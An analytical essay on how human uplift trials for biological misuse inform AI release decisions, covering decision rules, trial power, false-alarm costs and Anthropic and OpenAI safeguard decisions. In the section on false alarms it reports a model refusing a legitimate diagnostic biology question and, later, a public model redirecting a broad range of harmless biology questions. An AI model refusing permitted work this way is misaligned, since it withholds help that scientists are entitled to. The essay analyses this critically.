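For some decisions there is hardly any basis for a probability. For example, if no bench trial has tested how much AI helps experienced scientists, analysts could reasonably give very different figures. The economist Charles Manski has long worked on this problem in medicine and public policy. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) argues that credible research often yields partial identification, meaning that the data and defensible assumptions only narrow an effect to a range. To choose a policy under such uncertainty, he focuses on the minimax regret criterion.

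Regret is the difference between the loss from the action taken and the loss from the action that would have been best. If uplift turns out to be dangerous and the developer did not apply the safeguard, the regret is H − C, because the safeguard would have averted the harm H but caused a loss of C. If uplift is harmless and the developer applied the safeguard, the regret is C. Under the minimax regret rule, the developer chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smaller. The developer should therefore apply the safeguard if C is less than H − C, which means that C is less than half the harm the safeguard could avert.

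An older criterion, minimax, compares the worst possible losses instead. The worst loss is C with the safeguard and H without it, so minimax favours the safeguard whenever C is less than H, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey called this extreme pessimism and objected that it treats nature as an opponent trying to do the decision-maker as much harm as possible. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when. Misuse comes closer than most problems to involving a real opponent, since attackers look for weak points, but their determination doesn't make the model more capable.

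Evidence can help narrow the probability of dangerous uplift to a range, even if it can't settle on one number. Suppose analysts can defend any probability between 2% and 30%, and a safeguard that costs C would prevent harm H if the uplift is dangerous. The largest regret is 0.30H − C without the safeguard, at a probability of 30%, and C − 0.02H with it, at 2%. These are equal when C is 16% of H, so minimax regret favours the safeguard if it costs less than that.

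The answer depends on the two ends of the range, which are often the least reliable part of the evidence. If the upper end were 60%, the cut-off would rise from 16% to 31%. Decision-makers who use minimax regret don't have to choose a single probability, but they still have to judge which possibilities to take seriously.

The criterion can also favour a mixture of two policies. If the loss from applying the safeguard is a fifth of the harm it could avert, the largest regret is smallest when the developer applies it to 80% of users and exempts the rest. This calculation assumes that harm falls in proportion to the share of users covered. That is a poor assumption for misuse, because attackers would try to get into the exempt group, though it might be reasonable for a drug, since one patient's treatment usually has little effect on another's health. A developer who exempts some users therefore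 needs to check who they are rather than choose them at random.

### Whether to wait for a better study

When the evidence is poor, a developer who waits for a better study must still either restrict the model until the result arrives or run the risk until then.

Suppose a safeguard imposes a loss of 10 but prevents a loss of 100 if uplift is dangerous, and the probability of danger is 13%. The expected loss is 10 with the safeguard and 13 without it, so a developer who has to decide now should apply it. If a perfect study could first show whether uplift is dangerous, the developer would apply the safeguard only if it was, and the expected loss would fall to 1.3 (13% of 10). Perfect information is therefore worth 8.7, and no real study can be worth more than that for this decision.

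A real trial with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate would be worth about 7.1, because its result would usually lead to the right choice. A trial with 20% power, roughly what Active Site's design has to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, would be worth nothing, because the developer would apply the safeguard whatever the trial found. Even a null result would lower the probability of danger only from 13% to about 11%, which is still above the 10% needed to justify the safeguard.

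A study's usefulness depends on the decision as well as the design, so a weak trial can still be valuable if the decision is closer. If the safeguard cost 12 instead of 10, a null result from the same trial would change the developer's choice. Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, argues that statistical decision theory should replace hypothesis testing in choosing medical treatments. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, apply this to planning trials. They argue that statistical power is at most loosely connected to good treatment choice, and propose choosing a sample size that allows near-optimal decisions. An uplift team could do the same by working out beforehand which results would change the release decision and how serious the remaining errors would be.

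A trial costs little compared with the harm at stake in biology. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, between its figures for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Time and staff are scarcer. The project took a team of four more than a year, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. A study that reports after the release is too late to inform that decision, though it can still inform later changes to the safeguards.

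### Who has to prove what

In policy debates, this trade-off becomes an argument about who bears the burden of proof. One side wants evidence that AI adds to a danger before governments or companies impose restrictions, while the other wants developers to show that a model is safe enough before they release it.

One argument for requiring positive evidence of harm before restricting a technology is that people can imagine almost unlimited harms. If a plausible story were enough to justify restrictions, few useful technologies would escape them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks relative to existing computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly appealed to evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In their book *AI Snake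 Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all probability estimates for the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

Biological attacks are rare, which gives this side some support. According to Transformer, the deadliest in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept the value of evidence but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are new, hard to study or inconvenient for the companies that hold the data. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Past safety can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on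 its tenth flight in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of failing, nine successes in a row would happen nearly 40% of the time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies similar reasoning to biology in an essay that Transformer quotes. He argues that if powerful AI gives many malicious people an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually do it. On this view, a long period without attacks is little reassurance, because the lack of skill that prevented them may be disappearing. His conclusion depends partly on a guess about how many such people exist.

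Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring risk assessments or incident reports. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence and are much less burdensome.

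In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. They also call for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, which narrows the dispute considerably. Casper and colleagues object that the proposals are vague and give regulators no particular role. They also object that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not list, and that a later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

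Process rules don't settle whether to release a model, though. A law that requires an uplift trial still leaves the developer to choose what to do when the result is inconclusive. Under the expected-loss rule, requiring a 95% probability of dangerous uplift before adding a safeguard makes sense only if the loss from the safeguard is 95% of the harm it averts, which makes a false alarm 19 times as bad as a miss. Requiring the probability to fall below 5% before removing the safeguard makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Both standards apply the same rule to different estimates of these losses, so people who disagree about the burden of proof could make more progress by stating how bad they think each error would be.

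The second position resembles the cannot-rule-out standard, which several developers have adopted in some form. Under that standard, safeguards apply unless the evidence rules out the dangerous capability. As in any test that uplift is negligible, the result depends on the margin and the confidence level. At a 5% limit, the pooled Active Site estimate rules out a tripling (probability about 1%) but not a doubling (13%). The developer would therefore need the safeguard if the margin were a doubling but not if it were a tripling, and the data can't be used to choose between those margins.

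Another reason for the cannot-rule-out standard is the incentives it gives developers. If restrictions require proof of harm, a developer can avoid producing that proof by running no trials. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers in documents that could later be used against them in court. Under a cannot-rule-out standard, a developer that wants to drop a safeguard has a reason to pay for a good study. It may also have a reason to design a study that is likely to find nothing, so someone independent needs to check the design.

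The objection is that this standard can make restrictions permanent. No laboratory trial will be large enough to rule out a rise of 1 percentage point, so a developer that treats such a rise as dangerous can never show that the model is safe, even if it is harmless. That is acceptable when a safeguard imposes little burden, but when the burden is heavy, a standard that no feasible study can meet amounts to a ban, and the developer or regulator ought to defend it as a ban.

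### What false alarms cost

Safeguards can lead a model to refuse legitimate biologists' questions. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick report asking several models to research how a soap-like substance helps laboratories detect infections in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four leading models with public weights answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, gave Opus 5's answer a score of 75% and the others between 60% and 85%, and one of the two best answers cost five cents.

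Quick wrote the only question and graded the answers, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is best. The refusal is still a clear false alarm. If attackers can easily switch to an unrestricted model, the filter averts less harm, so H is smaller. But a good answer about a diagnostic method does not show that the open models would help equally well with an attack, where small differences in reliability could decide the outcome.

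Even an accurate filter will block far more legitimate requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, ten of them from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones will stop nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 1,100 false alarms for each dangerous request caught. If each false alarm wastes $20 of a scientist's time, the filter is worthwhile when catching a dangerous request prevents more than about $22,000 of expected harm. An epidemic would cost far more than that, so the filter could be worthwhile even if a caught request would have had only a tiny chance of leading to one.

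The $20 figure may be far too low, however. A refusal can do more harm than a few minutes' delay if it interrupts a long automated task or leads a laboratory to stop using the best available model. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in affected fields to keep a backup model. If refusals slow the development of vaccines or diagnostic tests, the safeguard also weakens defences against the outbreaks it is meant to prevent. An analysis that counts the lives a filter might save should also count these losses.

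Developers can reduce the disruption from false alarms without giving up the protection by exempting vetted researchers, or by narrowing the filter to the stages of a project where trials show that AI helps. METR suggests introducing safeguards before they are urgently needed, so that developers can use testing and customer feedback to reduce wrong refusals. A safeguard that disrupts legitimate work less is worth applying at a lower probability of danger, so spending money on a better filter can settle a decision that another trial would leave open.

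### Releases that can and cannot be undone

The simple rule treats the choice between two actions as final. A company that hosts its own model can reverse that choice later, which affects how much risk it makes sense to accept at the start.

Suppose the probability of dangerous uplift is 5%. The harm without a safeguard would be 100 a year if the uplift is dangerous, and the safeguard costs 10 a year. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that withholding a model's weights also costs 10 a year in lost benefits and prevents the same harm. A study will reveal the truth after one year, and the model will matter for five. The expected losses are:

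| Decision | First year | Next four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host without a safeguard, add one if the study finds danger | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Host with a safeguard, remove it if the study finds none | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Publish the weights now | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Withhold the weights, publish if the study finds no danger | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Never publish the weights | 10 | 40 | 50 |

For the hosted model, the best choice is to begin without the safeguard, which is also the result under the simple rule, since 5% is below the 10% cut-off. For the weights, if the only options were publishing now and never publishing, publishing would be better, with a loss of 25 against 50. But withholding them until the study's results are available cuts the loss to 12. In this example, waiting is better than publishing immediately whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%, less than a quarter of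 the usual cut-off. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer act on what it learns, and a calculation based only on the present evidence leaves that out.

METR similarly argues that when a developer releases a model before a trial has finished, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. This doesn't hold for releases that the developer can't undo, or when too much could go wrong before the next trial produces results.

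The release of a hosted model can also be only partly reversed. A company can block future requests, but it can't recall answers it has already given or undo an attack. To block requests quickly, it also needs a safeguard that is ready to use. METR thinks that the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks probably took teams of engineers months to build. If the company in the example needed another six months after the study to build its filter, the expected loss from starting without one would rise from 7 to about 9. If the delay were 14 months or more, the company would do better to start with the safeguard, assuming one were available.

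The loss of benefits while a developer waits is also irreversible. A scientist who needed the model this year gains nothing from its publication next year. If withholding the weights meant losing benefits worth 30 a year instead of 10, publishing immediately would be the better choice at a 5% probability of danger. Waiting is worthwhile only if a study is under way and somebody has said what result would lead to publication. Otherwise, the developer is in practice choosing between publishing now and never publishing.

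## How developers have used uplift trials in release decisions

Developers have so far added biological safeguards without waiting for a trial to show that a model needed them. They have relied on trials more when concluding that a model did not yet need stronger ones. Most published cases come from Anthropic, which describes its tests in a system card, a long report issued with each model.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

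OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published in January 2024, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten. The biologists assigned GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse such questions.

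GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for measuring several outcomes, though OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the adjustment. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, a study like this has 80% power only for an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of most research on people. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

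GPT-4 had already been on sale for ten months, so the study could not have affected its release. OpenAI presented the study as preparation for testing later models.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made its first major decision about biological safeguards in May 2025. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, which preceded version 3.0, tied each capability threshold to a set of "Required Safeguards" called an AI Safety Level. Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required better protection of the model's weights against theft and safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

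Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans:

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
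| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

These are ratios of average marks, so they are not comparable with the risk ratios from a laboratory trial. A plan that scores 63% does not have a 63% chance of working. Every participant had at least one critical failure, with or without AI.

Anthropic's threat analysis had treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

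That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. Anthropic does not explain the ± figures. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, and the other usual interpretations make it wider. The data therefore could not rule out a true ratio of 2.8 or more. Under the same assumptions, the interval for Sonnet 4 ends at about 2.5, which is below 2.8.

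The upper limit was less useful because the trial could not have produced the alarming ratio of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. The trial could have reached this if it means that the AI group had to score 80%, but not if it means a rise of 80 percentage points, because the control group's score left room for only 75.

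Other tests separated the two models more clearly. In two long virology tasks that AI agents attempted without human participants, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.64. Anthropic treated a score above 0.8 as evidence of the ASL-3 capability and a score below 0.5 as evidence against it. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, who questioned the models over three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. But Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than earlier Claude models and well below the 27 that would have caused concern.

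Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, but had planned to do so before it had these results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they might be required, and wanted to start improving them in use. According to the report, Anthropic's policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed and to remove the protections later.

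The trial mattered more to the decision on Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time without ASL-3 safeguards, but its influence was still limited. The participants had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

### ChatGPT agent and the other developers

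OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code to complete tasks for a user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

It took that decision without publishing a new uplift trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers published the same month, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The comparison evidently leaves out older work, because OpenAI's GPT-4 study is missing. It also can't include trials that companies have kept private, and some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about will never be published.

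Other kinds of published evidence are harder to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss tested models without human users. The Active Site trial had industry funding and included models from three companies, but was not designed to inform any one of their releases. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Claude gives more biological uplift than a rival model or whether Anthropic measures uplift more often.

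### Two expert trials near the next threshold

Once ASL-3 was in place, Anthropic had to decide whether newer models needed ASL-4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A trial with novices could not test for this, so Anthropic recruited people with PhD-level expertise and asked them to write a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology project.

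Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives two warning limits that the company registered in advance. One was an average score more than twice the control group's, and the other was fewer than 4.5 critical failures per person in the AI group, out of a possible 18. Neither limit was crossed. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8%, 1.97 times the control group's score, and made an average of 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic doesn't state how many people took part.

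The ratio of 1.97 was just below the first limit of 2. It implies that the control group averaged about 33.9%. If the group had averaged 33.3%, the ratio would have passed the limit.

The ratio also depends on the time allowed. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in an earlier trial of Opus 4 had two. The published ratios imply that the control average rose from about 27% to 34%, and Anthropic attributes the rise to the extra time. A longer trial can raise scores in both groups while lowering the ratio, so how strict a fixed limit of 2 is depends on the trial's length.

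Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4 and released it under ASL-3. Its main argument was that one critical failure would probably make a protocol unusable, and participants using the model still made nearly six critical failures on average. It called both limits highly conservative and noted that a written protocol may be weak evidence of how well someone could carry it out. The company acknowledged that the conclusion was less clear than it would like, partly because restricted access to information limited its understanding of the actors involved.

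Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out the capability, even though the model's ratio was about 10% below its limit. It did not do the same for Opus 4.5, whose ratio was only 1.5% below its limit. The critical failures are a fair reason for treating the cases differently, though everyone in the Opus 4 trial had made at least one as well. The cost of ASL-4 security may also have mattered, although Anthropic does not give it as a reason. ASL-4 security is much harder to achieve than ASL-3 security because it had to protect the weights from theft by states.

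Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the human trials an even larger role. Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, but most of them could no longer do so for the new model. Opus 4.5 had exceeded the relevant limit on three of six computational biology tasks, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it on all six. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on uplift trials and on experts who probed the model directly.

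One of the two trials tested whether the model could raise good molecular biologists to the level of the world's best. Anthropic split 20 people with PhDs into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. It had registered in advance that the result would count as worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The AI group scored about twice as high as the control group. But the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, so Anthropic treated the uplift as real but not enough to count as worrying.

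Because both conditions are required, a large ratio between the scores of two poor sets of plans does not count as a serious danger. The requirement also makes the result depend on a few exceptional people. If one expert in 20 could succeed fully with the model's help, a group of ten would include no such expert about 60% of the time.

The second trial repeated the virology task. People with Opus 4.6 scored 52% and made 6.6 critical failures, a worse result than with Opus 4.5, although the new model did better on Anthropic's other biology tests. The participants had three days instead of four, which may explain the drop. The result is a reason not to assume that a model with higher test scores always gives people more uplift. The comparison is also inexact, because Anthropic now reported the Opus 4.5 group's results as 61% and 5.6 failures, which differed from the figures in the earlier card,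 and did not explain why.

### A limit that moved

Before judging Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the virology trial's warning limit from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. It said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it considered the lower figure more representative of the obstacles people would face in carrying out a protocol. Opus 4.6's result was on the safe side of both limits, so the change did not affect that decision.

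The change in the limit affected how the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was interpreted. Anthropic published a card for the model in April 2026. According to *Section 2* of an online summary of the card, people with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none produced a complete protocol. That result would have met the original limit but was far from meeting the new one. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* gives 11.6 failures for the control group, so people with the model had nearly two-thirds fewer.

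Suppose each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others, and a protocol works only if it contains none. At the old limit, an average of 4.5 failures, an expert's chance of producing a working protocol is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. At the new limit, an average of 1.8, it is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Anthropic's argument for the change has some force, since hardly anyone would produce a usable protocol at the old limit. But a decision-maker who worries about a success rate of even 1% should want a warning well before the rate reaches 15%.

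Failures are probably not independent. A few very able people may have none while others have many, so groups with the same average number of failures can produce quite different numbers of perfect protocols. The share of participants without a critical failure would measure danger better than the average.

Anthropic considered expert assessments as well as the trial when it judged Mythos Preview. The experts found that the model made its experimental designs too complex and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The company restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, so the biology trial made no visible difference to who could use it.

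### From required safeguards to an overall assessment

Six weeks before publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic changed the policy under which it used uplift trial results, moving from version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0. The card includes a section on the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic determined whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the answer decided which safeguards were required. Under version 3.0, it assesses overall risk in Risk Reports, taking account of the safeguards it has in place. It still states whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but that finding is now part of a wider judgement.

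The imprecision of the trials is a good argument for the change. Suppose a trial measures the logarithm of a ratio with a standard error of 0.2, about the precision of the Opus 4 trial on the most favourable reading. A model with a true ratio of 2.4 would still come out below 2 in about 18% of trials. If a rule required entirely different safeguards at 1.97 and 2.03, the choice between them would depend heavily on chance. An overall assessment can treat these nearly identical results alike.

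However, the change weakens the commitment. Under the old policy, an outsider could point to a crossed threshold and ask where the required safeguards were. If a company weighs everything together, it doesn't have to act on any single result, and after seeing all the evidence it can give more weight to the reassuring parts. Version 3.0 makes this discretion more explicit, but the old policy allowed it too, since Anthropic described its trial limits as reference points for a decision by its chief executive and a senior safety officer.

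Anthropic also reworded its higher biological threshold, shifting the emphasis from improving a programme's performance to replacing scarce specialists. The earlier threshold, CBRN-4, concerned whether a model could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Its successor, CB-2, concerns whether a model could enable a well-resourced team to develop novel weapons without recruiting world-leading specialists.

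The virology trial compared experts who had the model with experts who had only the internet. To test directly whether the model can replace a leading specialist, a trial would need a third group of teams working with such a specialist. If teams with the model did as well as those teams, the model would have replaced the specialist for that task. Finding only that teams with the model did twice as well as teams with neither would show uplift but would not settle the CB-2 question.

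### Mythos 5 and the models that followed

In June 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to known weapons, but judged that it did not reach the higher CB-2 threshold. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and stated that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

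These statements can both be true if the model saves a capable team time and helps it avoid mistakes but can't replace its most specialised member. The harm from significant uplift doesn't depend on whether the model has fully replaced anyone, so a finding that CB-2 was not crossed is less reassuring than it seems.

Anthropic acted on the risk as well as the threshold, introducing protections related to both CB-1 and CB-2. It gave the public version, Fable 5, the stricter safeguards, which affected legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi writes that they redirected a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to the older Opus 4.8.

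For several other models, Anthropic relied on comparing them with a model it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic made the same argument for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and said, with some uncertainty, that the model gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop weapons. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, and again found CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

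If a new model is weaker in every relevant respect than one that already has adequate safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough for it. This comparison is practical because recruiting experts for every release would be very hard. Anthropic released at least seven models between late May and the end of September 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. The latest in its *Transparency Hub* (2026) is Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper complement to Opus 5.5.

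But a model that is "no more capable overall" could still be more helpful in biology. The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 show that test scores and human performance can move in opposite directions, even if the different time limits explain part of the gap. And if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it may also have been wrong about every model it cleared by comparison with Mythos 5.

Anthropic could not use this method for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, because the model was its most capable yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement as before, with additional biology and cybersecurity safeguards in the public version. Anthropic again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2.

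### What the critics dispute

Outside critics have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but found the published evidence too thin to establish them. After the release of Opus 4.5, the main objection was that Anthropic had relied mostly on one written trial, whose result was almost exactly at the limit. A reader who assumes that Opus 4.5 was not much more capable than earlier models could still find the conclusion plausible, but that assumption does not come from the trial.

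Anthropic had acknowledged much of this. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible, and said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into the real world. Its defence is that it combined the trial with automated tests, expert questioning and a week of testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. This answers the charge that it used only one test, but does not make up for the unreported group size in a trial that came within 2% of its own limit.

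In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi argued that releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct, but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to get the answer right reliably for Opus 5.

Reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision also agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they were concerned that the judgement rested on so few people. Some of the expert assessments may have involved fewer than ten specialists, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one qualified chemist in five would notice a serious danger, three chosen at random would all miss it about half the time, and nine would all miss it about 13% of the time.

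They also questioned whether one automated test had shown the model's full ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, time worth several hundred dollars at a specialist's rate. The model had a budget of a million tokens (the units of text it processes), which would cost about $50. An attacker with more money could let it work for longer. The objection is sound if the model's score would have kept rising with more computing, which Anthropic could check cheaply by running the test with several budgets.

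The reviewers' most serious complaint was that no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities had been disclosed, although outsiders had examined other risks. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details from the public, because exact results and limits could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to a trusted assessor. In 2025 the company reported sharing its complete biological assessments with outside testing partners, so it already has a way to do this.

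Another criticism is that the thresholds themselves favour the finding "not crossed". According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, a developer needs evidence covering nearly the whole process of making a weapon before it can find that a model has crossed CB-2, but needs to identify only one missing or uncertain step to find that it has not. There will always be such a step, because no company can ethically test the whole process.

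The argument correctly describes how Anthropic reasoned about Opus 4.5, when it gave more weight to critical failures in written protocols than to a doubling in average score. But the direction of the bias depends on who bears the burden of proof as well as on which tests are possible. If a developer has to rule out a capability, a missing test counts against the model. Anthropic also lacked evidence about the whole process for Opus 4, and it responded by adding safeguards.

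The post proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on measurements such as how much time AI saves in a trial or how much correction its advice needs. A company would commit in advance to a response at each level. Anthropic's record supports advance commitments more strongly than it supports additional warning levels. Its automated tests already provided early warnings, and recent models exceeded most of them. Anthropic usually responded by treating the test as no longer informative and relying on harder ones. New warning levels would be set aside in the same way unless each required a specific response.

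Anthropic counters that a model that exceeds an early limit may still be safe, but the test can no longer show it. This is true of many of the tests. By the time of Opus 4, even the older Sonnet 3.7 had surpassed the expert average on a set of virology questions, and a company that imposed its strictest safeguards at that point would have acted much too early. The same summary quotes Anthropic on a "zone of ambiguity" in which a company may spend a long time before it can show that a model is safe or dangerous. An early warning could trigger a lighter response than the strictest safeguards, such as an outside review or a larger trial.

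### When a trial changed the decision

| Model | Result of the human trial | Decision | Apparent role of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No significant difference | Already on sale | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | Ratio of 2.53, acceptable up to 2.8 | ASL-3 added | Supported a plan made earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ratio of 1.70 on the same test | No ASL-3 | One of several reassuring results |
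| ChatGPT agent | No trial published | High safeguards added | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio of 1.97, warning above 2 | ASL-3 kept, no ASL-4 | Central |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 critical failures, warning below 1.8 | ASL-3 kept, no ASL-4 | Central, together with expert testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 critical failures, original warning below 4.5 | Access limited because of hacking risks | No visible effect on access |

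None of these cases shows a trial result alone leading a developer to add a safeguard. Opus 4 comes closest, but Anthropic had already decided to protect its next leading model. The trial may still have strengthened that decision, and a very low uplift ratio might have led the company to remove the safeguards later. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent without publishing a trial.

Trials had the most influence on the release decisions for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, where Anthropic used them to justify not moving to ASL-4. These decisions call for the strongest evidence because misreading the results would leave a model without protection it needed. But the trials involved either 20 people or an unstated number, and in one case Anthropic changed a warning limit between models.

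Timing is a less suspicious explanation for part of this pattern, since good filters take longer to build than a developer usually has between training and launch. If Anthropic had waited for the Opus 4 trial before starting work on ASL-3, it would have had to delay the release or launch without the safeguards. A company that wants protections ready at launch has to commit to them based on trends in earlier models. It can then use the trial to confirm the choice or justify relaxing it, but the results come too late to start the work. Likewise, if the ASL-4 protections were not ready when Opus 4.5 was, Anthropic would have had to respond to a ratio of 2.03 by delaying the model or overriding its own warning.

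## How a measured effect goes out of date

The human trials behind these decisions tested particular models, and developers have since released successors to most of them. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that if a team repeated a study with the same people six months later, the world would probably have changed in meaningful ways. A developer can still use an old result, but has to work out what has changed and whether those changes would raise or lower the estimate.

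### What changes after a study ends

Newer models usually give better answers, so an uplift estimate made with an older model tends to be too low for its successors. But a new model may refuse more requests or be worse at the task, as Opus 4.6 may have been in Anthropic's virology trial.

A model can also become more useful without changing, because other companies develop tools and techniques for using it. METR notes that this could take months. A trial that starts soon after a model's release will therefore tend to underestimate how much the same model can help people a year later. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep improving the tools indefinitely.

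Users' skill usually pushes in the same direction. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that people confuse how well users can do a task with AI today with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. A trial measures current use, even though a safety decision often depends on what users could do with that practice. But practice doesn't always make people more impressed with AI. Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them. The AI group may have been learning which answers to distrust, which is itself a useful skill.

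Better tools for the control group can lower the estimate. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI and 10% with the first capable model. Two years later, they succeed 15% of the time with models anyone can use and 18% with the newest one. The uplift from a new model has fallen from 5 percentage points to 3 when measured against the available alternatives, but risen from 5 to 13 when measured against no AI. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem because gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large rise in what people can do.

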